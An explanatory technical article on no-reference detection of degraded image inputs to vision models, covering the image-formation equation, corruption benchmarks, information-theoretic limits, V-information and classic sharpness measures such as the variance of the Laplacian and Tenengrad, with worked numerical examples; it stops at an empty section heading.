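# Detecting degraded image and sensor inputs to AI models without a reference

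## How a camera's images degrade and why the model gives no sign

A vision model is a program, nearly always a trained neural network, that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns an answer, such as a label for the main object, boxes around pedestrians, a sentence or a movement for a robot arm. The image degrades when mud covers the lens, the focus drifts or the light fails. Engineers trying to detect this in a running system usually have only the received image. The field of image quality assessment develops methods for scoring the quality of an image. A no-reference method computes the score from the received image alone, without a clean copy of the same scene. Most of the field's methods are designed to predict how good an image looks to people. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (Wang, Zhang and Lin, 2025) instead defines quality by how much a degraded image changes or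 worsens the vision model's answers.

### From the scene to the model

A lens in focus gathers the light from one point of the scene into one small spot on the sensor. If the focus is off, the spot widens into a disc, neighbouring discs overlap, and edges soften. Mud on the glass blocks the light over part of the frame and can leave the rest as sharp as before. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, lists 22 sources of trouble for car cameras, including scratches, pollutants inside the camera, vibrating mountings, ageing electronics and distortion from a curved windscreen. It gives no figures for how often each occurs.

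The sensor then collects light for a short time, called the exposure. Anything that moves across the image during the exposure leaves a streak. An object moving at 1,000 pixels per second smears over 10 pixels in a hundredth of a second. A longer exposure collects more light, which helps in the dark, but it also lengthens the streak.

Light arrives as photons, and the number that reach a pixel varies at random. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average varies by about 10 from one exposure to the next, or 10% of the signal. At 10,000 photons, it varies by about 100, or 1%. This variation is called shot noise, and it causes much of the grain in night images. The camera's electronics add more noise, and a bit error can change a single pixel's value to one far from the correct one.

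An image goes through several processing steps between the sensor and the model. Most colour sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, so a step called demosaicing fills in the other two. Software may then remove noise, sharpen edges, compress the file and resize it. Compression discards fine detail to save space, and a lost data packet can damage part of a frame. Resizing also removes detail, which is easy to overlook. Many image classifiers take an input of 224 by 224 pixels. When software shrinks a frame 1,080 pixels high to that size, a distant pedestrian 40 pixels tall becomes about 8 pixels tall, so the model gets very little detail even if the camera is working perfectly.

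### The standard equation

A short equation covers the optical and sensor part of this path:

$$y = h * x + n$$

Here $x$ is the scene as a perfect camera would record it, and $y$ is the image the real camera produces. The point spread function $h$ is the pattern into which the optics and motion spread a single point of light. It is a dot for a perfect camera, a disc for a defocused one and a streak for a moving one. The star denotes convolution, which replaces every point of $x$ with a copy of $h$ scaled by that point's brightness, then adds up the copies. The term $n$ is the random variation at each pixel.

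If $h$ spreads each point evenly over three pixels, a row of pixels across a sharp edge with values 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90 becomes 0, 0, 30, 60, 90, 90 (assuming the dark and bright areas continue past the ends). The brightness now rises from 0 to 90 in three steps instead of one. Noise then moves each value up or down a little.

The simplest assumption is that $n$ is white noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel and has equal power at all spatial frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine ones. "Gaussian" means that the noise values follow a bell-shaped distribution, which can be true of noise that isn't white.

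The equation is a simplification that does not fit every fault. Defocus varies with distance, so a single $h$ rarely holds for the whole frame. Shot noise grows with brightness. Mud mostly blocks light from the scene rather than spreading it. Compression and most other processing come after $y$ and can change both the blur and the noise.

### No clean copy

A full-reference measure compares a degraded image with the original, pixel by pixel or feature by feature. This is easy in a laboratory, where researchers start with a good photograph and damage it on purpose. A video encoder can also do it, because it has the frame from before compression. But a camera on a moving car records the scene only through its dirty lens, so there is no clean image $x$ to compare against. The previous frame can't serve as the reference, because the scene has changed since then and the same dirt was probably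 already on the lens.

So a no-reference measure must assess $h$ and $n$ from $y$ alone, because $x$ is unknown. In general, this problem has no unique solution. For example, a sharp photograph of a soft-edged cloud and a blurred photograph of a hard-edged object can contain much the same pixel values. Every such measure therefore relies on assumptions about what scenes usually look like.

Those assumptions matter most when the images start to change. A quality shift is a change in how well the camera records the scene, such as when road dirt builds up on the lens over a week and the same street comes out hazier. A content shift is a change in what is in front of the camera while recording quality stays the same, such as when the car leaves a street of shopfronts and enters a tunnel with smooth grey walls. A sharpness measure, a number meant to fall as an image becomes more blurred, may drop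 in both cases, even though only the dirty lens needs cleaning.

### What blur and noise did to earlier networks

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, ran what they describe as the first large-scale test of such damage on natural images. They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes, and degraded copies with blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression, one distortion at a time. They blurred images by convolving them with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation ranged from 1 to 9 pixels. For noise, they added independent Gaussian values to each colour component of each pixel, with standard deviations from 10 to 100. The blur and noise correspond to $h$ and $n$ in $y = h * x + n$, applied separately.

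Dodge and Karam tested four networks, and all of them lost accuracy quickly under blur, even at moderate levels. Noise did similar damage, though the two deeper networks declined more slowly. At a noise level of 90, average accuracy was below 20% on images that people could still recognise easily. JPEG compression did little harm until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. In one network, they found that blur barely changed the first layer's responses but greatly changed those of the last convolutional layer. They suggest that the networks may be sensitive to blur because they rely on texture, which blur removes.

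Three years later, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) turned this kind of test into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities each to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, and weather such as snow and fog. A separate validation set adds "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on the lens. A camera that records snow or fog faithfully is working properly, so the benchmark mixes quality shift with something closer to content shift.

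For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the network that had set the standard in 2012. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, with AlexNet at 100. A later network, ResNet-50, scored 76.7, but it also made far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. A second version of the score subtracts each network's clean error first, so it measures only the errors that corruption adds. On that version ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, so it was no better at coping with bad images despite being better at recognising objects. Some larger designs in the same study did improve on the second score, with ResNeXt-101 reaching 80.1.

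### Where current models stand

Training on far more data has improved these results, though unevenly. *DINOv3*, an image encoder from 2025, had the best ImageNet-C robustness of the encoders in its own paper's comparison. Moderate noise now does little harm to many models that answer questions about images. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) added Gaussian grain to computer-drawn geometry and physics scenes and put the same questions to ten commercial and other hosted models. At the strongest level, a standard deviation of 40, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score went from 64.1% to 64.0%, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 62.4% to 56.2%, the largest loss of the ten. However, drawn scenes are an easy case for noise, and several models scored so close to what they would get by always giving the same answer that their scores had little room to fall.

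Severe noise can still reduce accuracy sharply. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a system that joins a frozen image encoder to the language model GLM-5.3. On MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, moderate noise did not clearly lower the system's score, but severe noise lowered it by 21.42 points. Removing the image lowered it by 21.04. The two figures come from different selections of questions, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that the system did about as badly with severely noisy images as with none.

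The effect of blur depends on the task. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 diagrams exactly, both when they were clean and under the stronger of two blurs. JPEG compression at quality 30, which the networks of 2016 had tolerated, lowered the count to 153. The harsher quality 10 gave 160, so the amount of discarded detail cannot fully explain the errors. Blur did more harm in robot control. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested a robot-control model at three severities of each fault. From the mildest to the strongest, the model's success rate fell from 67% to 47% under defocus, from 63% to 53% under motion blur, and from 57% to 20.5% when something blocked part of the view. Gaussian noise lowered it only from 66% to 63.5%.

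How bad an image looks is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will drop. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested open-weight models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, a mild frosted-glass blur lowered the scores of nine of them by 8.1 points on average, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by 1.6. Resampling to a different resolution lowered scores by up to 34 points. These models cut an image into small patches, and Saxena and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that scores drop most when a distortion rearranges detail inside the patches.

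### Why the failure is silent

None of these losses produces an error message. In a typical classifier, the last step, the softmax, rescales the outputs so that they add up to one. It does this whether the input is a clean photograph, a blurred one or pure static, so the program that called the model always receives a full list of probabilities with one of them at the top. In an example from Dodge and Karam, an image of a Persian cat was labeled a "toy poodle" after slight blur and a "chow-chow" after added noise, both of which are valid labels in the usual format.

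They also found that the probability of the correct class fell as quality fell. A deployed system can't use this drop as a warning because it doesn't know which class is correct. It has only the highest probability, which can stay high when a wrong class takes first place. Text answers can hide the effect of poor image quality more thoroughly. In one example from *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the numbers a model read off an image changed as blur increased, but its final answer, the difference between them, stayed the same. In a car, the lack of warning is itself a safety problem, and a US investigation of Tesla concerns how well the company's software detects degraded camera views.

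### Checking a quality score against a model's errors

A separate quality score could supply the warning, provided it falls when the model starts to fail. Two statistics are commonly used to check this. To illustrate them, suppose a model has to recognise a stop sign in each of five images. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Image | Sharpness score | Probability of "stop sign" | Model's answer |
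|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 90 | 0.95 | right |
| B, mud over half the sign | 70 | 0.35 | wrong |
| C, slight blur | 60 | 0.80 | right |
| D, more blur | 40 | 0.60 | right |
| E, heavy blur | 20 | 0.10 | wrong |

Rank correlation measures how consistently two quantities put the same items in the same order, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's version, one of the yardsticks that Wang and colleagues use for quality measures, works on positions in place of values. Sharpness orders the images A, B, C, D, E. The probability of the correct answer orders them A, C, D, B, E. Image B is two places apart in the two lists, C and D are one place apart each, and A and E agree. With $d$ for the gap in places and $N$ for the number of images, the formula (when there are no ties) is

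$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{N(N^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$$

The AUC (area under the curve) needs only the last column. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Here the positive cases are the model's errors, and a lower sharpness score counts as a stronger warning. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. Image E is less sharp than all three correctly recognised images, so three pairs are in the right order. Image B is less sharp than A but sharper than C and D, which adds one more. The AUC is therefore 4/6, or about 0.67. Image B worsens both results because the visible half of the sign has crisp edges, which raise its sharpness score.

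Both statistics use only the order of the sharpness scores. Doubling every score would leave them unchanged, so neither can show at what score an alarm should go off. They are also very unstable with so few images. If the model had recognised the muddy sign, the AUC would have been 1.

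## What it means for an image to lose information

One model may recognise a blurred stop sign that another misses, so recognition depends on the model as well as the image. Information theory can measure how much the received image reveals about the scene, regardless of the model. By this measure, blur and noise have to be judged together, because the same amount of blur can cause a severe loss of information if it comes before the noise but very little if it comes after.

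### Contrast and noise at each spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine. A pattern's spatial frequency is its number of cycles per pixel, so stripes that repeat every six pixels have a frequency of 1/6. The modulation transfer function (MTF), written $|H(f)|$, is the fraction of contrast that an imaging system passes at each spatial frequency. It comes from the Fourier transform of the point spread function $h$, which gives the strength of each striped pattern in $h$. The MTF equals 1 for an even grey and usually falls as the stripes get finer.

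For a blur that spreads each point evenly over three pixels, the MTF in the direction of the blur is

$$|H(f)| = \frac{|1 + 2\cos(2\pi f)|}{3}$$

When each output pixel is the average of three neighboring pixels in a row, vertical stripes that repeat every six pixels keep two-thirds of their contrast. Stripes that repeat every three pixels vanish, because each average covers one full cycle. The finest stripes, which alternate from one pixel to the next, keep a third of their contrast but with light and dark swapped, so 0, 90, 0, 90 becomes 60, 30, 60, 30. In the same way, a motion streak 10 pixels long removes stripes that repeat every 10 pixels along the direction of motion.

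Low contrast does harm only if noise hides what is left of it. The signal-to-noise ratio at one spatial frequency is

$$\mathrm{SNR}(f) = \frac{|H(f)|^2\, S(f)}{N(f)}$$

where $S(f)$ is the scene's power at that frequency and $N(f)$ is the noise power. Power goes with the square of contrast, so the MTF enters squared. It multiplies only the signal, because the noise arises at the sensor, after the light has passed through the lens. White noise has the same $N(f)$ everywhere, while most scenes have far less power in fine detail than in broad shapes. Fine detail is therefore closest to the noise even in a sharp image, and it is usually the first thing that blur buries.

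The ratio also depends on the scene. When image content shifts towards smoother surfaces, $S(f)$ falls at fine frequencies, and so does the ratio. Medical physicists exclude the scene by using the noise-equivalent quanta, which *Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* defines as the squared MTF divided by the noise power spectrum, or $|H(f)|^2 / N(f)$ in the notation above.

### Counting bits

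Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a quantity is. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other. Take a single component of the image, meaning the strength of one striped pattern, and suppose that it varies from scene to scene along a bell curve with power $S$. The sensor adds independent Gaussian noise with power $N$, so the received value has power $S + N$. A Gaussian quantity with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e \sigma^2)$. Subtracting the part due to noise leaves the part due to the scene:

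$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\big(2\pi e (S+N)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e N) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

If the lens blurs the scene, $|H|^2 S$ replaces $S$. If the components are independent, the total for the image is the sum of the bits in each. A signal with the same power but a different distribution carries fewer bits, so the formula gives an upper limit for real scenes.

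A signal power of 100 and a noise power of 1 give $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 101$, or 3.33 bits, about enough to tell ten equally likely levels apart. If the lens goes out of focus so that the MTF at this frequency is 0.1, the signal power falls by a factor of 100, to 1. The noise power stays at 1, so only half a bit is left.

Suppose instead that the lens is sharp and software applies the same blur to the recorded image. The blur reduces the signal's power to 1 and the noise's power to 0.01. Their ratio is still 100, so the image still holds 3.33 bits. Anyone who knows the blur can undo it by multiplying the component by ten.

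Rounding can also lose information. Files usually store pixel values as whole numbers, and rounding to steps of 1 adds an error with a variance of about 1/12. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* treats this error as a little extra noise power. It hardly matters when the existing noise power is 1, but it is about eight times as large as a noise power of 0.01.

| Where the blur happens | Signal power | Noise power | Bits | Bits after rounding |
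|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 100 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| In the lens, before the noise | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| In software, after the noise | 1 | 0.01 | 3.33 | 1.78 |

The scene's edges are equally soft in both blurred images, yet before rounding, one image holds more than six times as many bits as the other. Measuring softness alone can't distinguish the two images, but estimating the noise would, because the standard deviation of the noise differs by a factor of ten.

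Camera testers have the same difficulty. Koren (2023), in *Measuring Camera Information Capacity with Slanted Edges*, complains that they usually measure sharpness and noise separately and then rely on experience to combine the two. His method computes a single information capacity from a photograph of a slanted edge, in bits per pixel or per image, for a stated sensitivity setting and chart contrast. A later version takes the difference in brightness across the edge as the signal because, Koren explains, stray light inside the camera can make the signal-to-noise ratio measured on flat grey patches look better than it is. Koren has a commercial interest in these measurements, since he works for Imatest, whose software makes them. The method also needs a test chart in front of the camera, which a car on the road doesn't have.

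Information grows with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so reducing noise adds little to a component that is already clear. Doubling a ratio of 100 adds only half a bit. *Information-driven design of imaging systems* (Pinkard, Kabuli and colleagues, 2024) found the same logarithmic pattern in a simulated one-dimensional camera, but information grew in direct proportion to the range of spatial frequencies that the optics passed.

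### Why later processing cannot add information

The data-processing inequality sets the limit on everything that happens after the sensor. If $x$ is the scene, $y$ the received image and $z$ anything computed from $y$ alone, then

$$I(x; z) \le I(x; y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The reason is simple: anyone who has $y$ can run the computation and get $z$, so $z$ can't reveal anything about the scene that $y$ doesn't. This holds for denoising, sharpening, enlargement and neural networks of any size. A reversible step, such as turning the image into its negative, loses nothing. Most steps lose something, and the losses depend on the processing chain. In an earlier paper, Koren found that a camera's own JPEG files had a different information capacity from files made from the same raw data, partly because of sharpening and noise reduction.

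A good restoration may well be closer to the real scene than the blurred image was, and this is consistent with the inequality. A restoration network has learned from other photographs what edges, faces and letters usually look like, and it uses this to make a good guess. Because this knowledge is about scenes in general, an observer who already had it would learn nothing more about this particular scene from the restored image than from the blurred one. If the network turns a smudged digit on a number plate into a crisp but wrong one, the sharper image misleads anyone who trusts it.

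Any additional information has to come from outside $y$. A second camera or another frame can supply it, because the result is then computed from more than $y$ alone.

### Information for a task

Most of the bits in a street image describe leaves, brickwork and road texture. The answer to "is this a stop sign?" contains at most one bit, and a choice among ten equally likely classes contains 3.32 bits. Task-specific information is the mutual information between the image and the correct answer. An image can lose much of its total information but little of its task-specific information, or the reverse.

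The ideal observer is the best possible classifier for a given task, and it uses the probability of each image under each possible answer. Pinkard and colleagues work through a small case in which the object is either one point of light or two close points, each half as bright. The two cases are equally likely, so the image can hold at most one bit of information about which one is present. With Gaussian noise, the ideal observer compares the received image with the two noiseless versions, pixel by pixel, and picks the closer one. It is right half the time if the image holds no information and always right if it holds one bit. In their calculations, a lens with lower resolution sometimes gave more information than a sharper one because its image was less noisy. Without noise, even very heavy blur would leave the two cases distinguishable in principle.

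For two possible images that differ by a known pattern with spectrum $D(f)$, the ideal observer's performance depends on the detectability index $d'$. This is the gap between its average responses to the two images, divided by the standard deviation of its response:

$$d'^2 = \int \frac{|H(f)|^2}{N(f)}\, |D(f)|^2\, df$$

*Quality evaluation of image‐based iterative reconstruction for CT* splits an index of this form into the same two factors. The fraction describes the imaging system, and $|D(f)|^2$ describes the task.

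The same blur can barely affect one task and make another nearly impossible, so no single score for the image can describe its effect on both. Suppose that a sharp camera gives $d' = 4$ both for the outline of a large sign and for the fine lettering on it. With two equally likely answers, the ideal observer is right 97.7% of the time on each. The lens then drifts out of focus, and the MTF falls to 0.9 at the frequencies of the outline and 0.1 at those of the lettering. For the outline, $d'$ falls to 3.6 and accuracy to 96.4%. For the lettering, $d'$ falls to 0.4 and accuracy to 57.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

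Total information can also fail to predict a real classifier's accuracy. Pinkard and colleagues simulated cameras that use a patterned mask or an array of tiny lenses instead of an ordinary lens, and trained networks to sort the images into ten classes. For each design, accuracy rose with the signal-to-noise ratio. But the images held roughly 100 times as much information as perfect classification requires, and the total did not predict which design would give the highest accuracy.

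### What a limited model can use

Real networks fall short of the ideal observer. They have a fixed size and learn from a finite set of examples, so an image can contain an answer that they can't extract. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates this with encryption. A limited reader can't use an encrypted text, and decrypting it increases the information the reader can use, although the message hasn't changed.

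Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition, called V-information. The letter $\mathcal{V}$ stands for a family of predictors, such as all the networks with a certain design. Each predictor $v$ takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for every possible answer $y$. (In this formula $x$ is the image and $y$ the answer, as is usual in this literature.) The V-information is

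$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H(Y) - \inf_{v \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 v[x](y)\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the image. The second is the average uncertainty that remains when the best predictor in the family uses the image, and it grows as that predictor gives less probability to the correct answer. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, so computation can create usable information.

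In another invented example, two answers are equally likely, so $H(Y)$ is one bit. The best small network always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on noisy images. Its remaining uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.6$, or 0.74 bits, so the V-information is 0.26 bits. Denoising makes more of the information in the images usable by a small network. The best one now gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, and the V-information rises to 0.68 bits. An ideal observer that gives 0.9 on the noisy images already gets 0.85 bits from them, and denoising can't raise that figure.

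Too little training data can have a similar effect. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice? (2025)* examines why engineers often clean up images before classifying them, even though the inequality implies that this has no benefit. It finds that cleanup helps even a classifier that would become optimal with enough training examples. Its denoising experiments vary training set size, class balance and noise level.

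V-information is an average over many images. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also describes a version for single cases, which is negative when the model would have done better by ignoring the input. This is close to what a monitor should measure for a bad frame. But computing either version requires the correct answers, as does computing the probability of the correct class.

### A test on simulated brain scans

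In *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (October 2025), Lu, Sengupta and colleagues applied V-information to image quality for what they say is the first time. They added small artificial lesions at random places in the white matter of 11,130 slices from brain scans of 1,113 healthy young adults. To imitate a cheaper scanner with a weaker magnet, they kept only the lower half of the spatial frequencies in each direction and added Gaussian noise. They then trained a network to restore the original slices from the degraded ones.

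The restored images scored much better on conventional full-reference measures. At the lower of two noise levels, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as pixel errors shrink, rose from 15.7 to 30.0 decibels. Structural similarity, which is 1 for a perfect copy, rose from 0.43 to 0.89. But the restoration did not reliably recover fine texture in the white matter.

Lu and colleagues then trained classifiers of five sizes to decide whether a slice contained a spot, using the degraded, restored or original images. They report that in one of their three combinations of noise and spot brightness, classifiers with two or three processing modules did better on the restored images, but larger ones did better on the degraded images, as measured by both V-information and AUC. This fits the theory well. Restoration made the spots easier for a small network to find but discarded information that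 a larger network could use, even though the restored images had much higher similarity scores.

In a second task, telling apart slices with no spot, one spot and two spots, however, restoration helped at every classifier size, although the larger classifiers gained little from it. So even fairly large networks may benefit from restoration, and the size at which it stops helping depends on the task.

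Lu and colleagues also argue that V-information is more sensitive than the usual scores. In one case, accuracy rose only from 0.96 to 0.97 between two stages of training, while V-information rose from 0.81 to 0.91. This makes sense in principle, because V-information can change with the model's probabilities even when its answers stay the same. But they computed V-information on the training images and the other scores on separate test images. A network can keep improving on its training images without improving on new ones, so part of the extra rise may be overfitting. The evidence for the reversal is stronger because it also appears in the AUC on test images.

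### Estimating information from the images themselves

V-information needs labelled answers, and the formulas for single frequencies need the MTF and the scene's power. Pinkard and colleagues estimate total information without either of them, from a set of noisy images and a description of the noise. They use the same subtraction as in the Gaussian formula:

$$I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $Y$ is the received image and $X$ is the image the same optics would produce without noise. $H(Y)$ is the total variation among the received images, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the part due to noise.

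$H(Y)$ is estimated by cutting the images into patches, fitting a probability model to some of them and checking how well it predicts the rest. An imperfect model makes the patches seem less predictable than they are, so the estimate tends to be too high, and the lowest estimate from several models is the best. The simplest model treats the pixels as Gaussian with the same statistics everywhere, and fits in as little as a tenth of a second. The most accurate is a neural network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, which takes about 100 seconds. The noise term comes from physics, such as the relation between shot noise and the number of photons.

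Pinkard and colleagues tested the estimates on colour photography, radio astronomy, cameras without ordinary lenses and microscopy of white blood cells. All the tests used simulated noise. Higher estimates generally corresponded to better reconstructed images or better predictions about the cells, so the method can compare camera designs before anyone builds the software that will use the images.

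The calculation is harder to use for monitoring a camera in service. It assumes that the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at neighbouring pixels, which is roughly true of a raw sensor but not of an image after demosaicing, denoising or compression. It breaks down below about 20 photons per pixel, so it doesn't work for very dark scenes. It also needs many images, so it can rate a camera's output over a period but can't flag a single bad frame.

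The method assumes that the optics stay fixed, and this is the assumption most likely to fail on the road. If dust, lighting or alignment changes from one image to the next, the images vary more, and the method counts the extra variation as information about the scene. Pinkard and colleagues warn that this inflates the estimate, and suspect it did so for one of their microscope settings. They propose giving the probability model calibration images or other data on the state of the optics, but leave this to future work. On a car camera, patches of mud that shift from day to day could raise the estimate while hiding the road.

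A change in what the camera records can also mislead the method. Plainer scenes produce less varied images, which lower the estimate even if the lens is just as clean. A drop from one week to the next points to a camera fault only if the camera recorded similar scenes in both weeks.

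## Measuring sharpness and blur without a reference

A camera monitor must score each frame as it arrives, and most sharpness measures quick enough for this come from autofocus. An autofocus system moves the lens, measures sharpness at each position and returns to the one with the highest score. The scene stays the same throughout, so only the focus can change the score. A camera monitor applies the same formulas to changing scenes and usually compares the score with a fixed threshold.

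### The variance of the Laplacian

The Laplacian is the second derivative of brightness. It measures how far a pixel differs from its neighbours. Software converts the image to grey, usually with values from 0 to 255, then multiplies each pixel and its four nearest neighbours by the weights in this kernel and adds up the results:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

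The sum is zero on an even surface and on a steady ramp from dark to bright. At a crisp edge it is large and positive on the dark side, and large and negative on the bright side. The score is the variance of these sums over all $|\Omega|$ pixels of the image:

$$V = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(x,y)} \big(\nabla^2 I(x,y) - \mu\big)^2$$

Here $\nabla^2 I$ is the Laplacian response and $\mu$ is its mean, which is close to zero in most images. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) uses this formula among its measures of excess detail, artefacts and noise in generated images, so a high score doesn't always indicate a good image.

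The sharp edge used earlier, 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 90, gives the responses 0, 0, 90, −90, 0, 0. The three-pixel blur turns the edge into 0, 0, 30, 60, 90, 90, which gives the responses 0, 30, 0, 0, −30, 0. The sum of the squared responses falls from 16,200 to 1,800. In an image 100 pixels wide with one such edge running from top to bottom, the variance of the responses falls from 162 to 18.

The method takes very little computation. It needs a handful of additions per pixel, or roughly ten million for a 1,920 by 1,080 frame, plus a pass to compute the variance.

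Published versions differ in ways that change the score. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024), which follows a 2000 paper by Pech-Pacheco and colleagues, measures the spread around the mean of the absolute responses, which changes the result. It also reverses the signs in the kernel, without affecting the variance. Another common kernel includes the four diagonal neighbours and has −8 in the centre. It gives the example edge nine times the score, so a threshold chosen for one kernel won't work for the other.

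### Why blur lowers the score

A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the amplitude at spatial frequency $f$ by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

The exponent contains the square of the frequency, so blur removes fine detail long before it changes broad shapes. The Laplacian responds most strongly to the fine detail that blur removes first. It multiplies the amplitude of vertical or horizontal stripes by $4\sin^2(\pi f)$, which is close to zero for broad stripes and reaches 4 for the finest ones.

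| Stripes repeat every | Laplacian multiplies amplitude by | Amplitude left after blur, σ = 1 pixel | Amplitude left after blur, σ = 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 4 | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 6 pixels | 1 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 pixels | 0.10 | 95% | 82% |
| 60 pixels | 0.011 | 99% | 98% |

The variance depends on the squares of these factors. Before any blur, stripes that repeat every six pixels add over 8,000 times as much to the score as equally strong stripes that repeat every 60 pixels. The score is therefore very sensitive to the first pixel or so of blur.

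A Laplacian measure is much less useful for comparing badly blurred images than nearly sharp ones, because badly blurred images have little fine detail left to lose. This makes autofocusing harder for microscopes that start far from focus. *An enhanced mountain climbing search algorithm to enable fast and accurate autofocusing* reports that a Laplacian measure is most sensitive near the best focus, and that far from it the system can have difficulty determining which way to move.

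### Gradient energy

The Tenengrad measure, named after Jay Tenenbaum, uses the first derivative. *Evaluation of Focus Measures for Hyperspectral Imaging Microscopy Using Principal Component Analysis* describes it as the benchmark among gradient measures. The software applies two Sobel kernels, one for horizontal changes in brightness and the other for vertical changes:

$$O_1 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad O_2 = O_1^{T}$$

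It then squares the two responses at each pixel and adds everything up:

$$T = \sum_{x,y} \big[(I * O_1)^2 + (I * O_2)^2\big]$$

Dividing the total by the number of pixels makes scores comparable across image sizes. Some versions count only gradients above a threshold, so that weak variations from noise don't add to the total. The two kernels need roughly two to three times as much arithmetic as the Laplacian, but this is still very little.

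For the example edge, the average per pixel falls from 2,592 to 1,440 after the blur, a drop of 44%, compared with 89% for the variance of the Laplacian. Tenengrad responds less to slight blur because the first derivative favours fine detail less strongly than the second derivative, which the Laplacian uses. As the calculations below show, it also responds less to noise.

### Edge width and just-noticeable blur

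Halving the contrast of an image cuts both scores to a quarter, even if its edges are as sharp as before. Measuring the width of the edges avoids this problem. The software finds the edge pixels with an edge detector. From each one, it moves outwards in both directions until the brightness stops rising or falling, and counts the pixels between the two ends. The blur score is the average width over all edges. The sharp example edge is 1 pixel wide and the blurred one is 3, whether the bright side has the value 90 or 45.

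The edge detector still needs a threshold to decide what counts as an edge, and a faint edge may fall below it. If the detector finds no edges in an image, the image gets no score. After edge detection, the remaining running time depends on the number of edges.

People notice the same blur more easily on some edges than on others. The just-noticeable blur measure allows for this by dividing each edge's width $w$ by the width $w_{\mathrm{JNB}}$ at which people begin to notice blur. In the usual version, $w_{\mathrm{JNB}}$ is 5 pixels when the contrast around the edge is at most 50 grey levels and 3 pixels when it is higher. The probability that someone notices the blur is

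$$P = 1 - e^{-(w/w_{\mathrm{JNB}})^{\beta}}$$

with $\beta$ about 3.6. An edge with a contrast of 90 and a width of 3 pixels has a probability of 63%. At a contrast of 45, the same width gives only 15%. The software works through the image in blocks, ignores blocks with very few edges, and combines the relative widths so that the widest edges count most.

The cumulative probability of blur detection (CPBD) combines the same probabilities more simply. It is the share of edges for which $P$ is at most 63%, the value at $w = w_{\mathrm{JNB}}$. A CPBD of 0.8 means people would probably not notice blur on 80% of the edges. This is easy to interpret, but the values of $w_{\mathrm{JNB}}$ come from experiments on human viewers, and a network may fail at a different width.

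### Re-blurring

Blurring changes a sharp image much more than an already blurred one. Crete and colleagues turned this into a score in 2007, and the scikit-image library includes it as "blur effect". The software blurs the image heavily in one direction and compares the differences between neighbouring pixels before and after. It adds up the decreases, ignores increases, and calculates what share of the original differences remains. It then does the same in the other direction and keeps the higher result. *Blind Motion Deblurring with Pixel-Wise Kernel Estimation via Kernel Prediction Networks* (2023) uses the score to judge restored images, on a scale from 0 (no blur) to 1 (maximum blur).

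For the example edge, we can use a three-pixel average as the second blur. The sharp row has a single difference of 90, which re-blurring reduces to 30. The loss is 60 out of 90, so the score is 30/90, or 0.33. The blurred row has three differences of 30. Re-blurring leaves the middle one unchanged and reduces the outer two to 20, so the loss is 20 out of 90 and the score is 70/90, or 0.78. Because the score is a ratio, changing the contrast of the whole image does not affect it. The method needs a second copy of the image and a few more passes over it.

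### Spectrum, phase and direction

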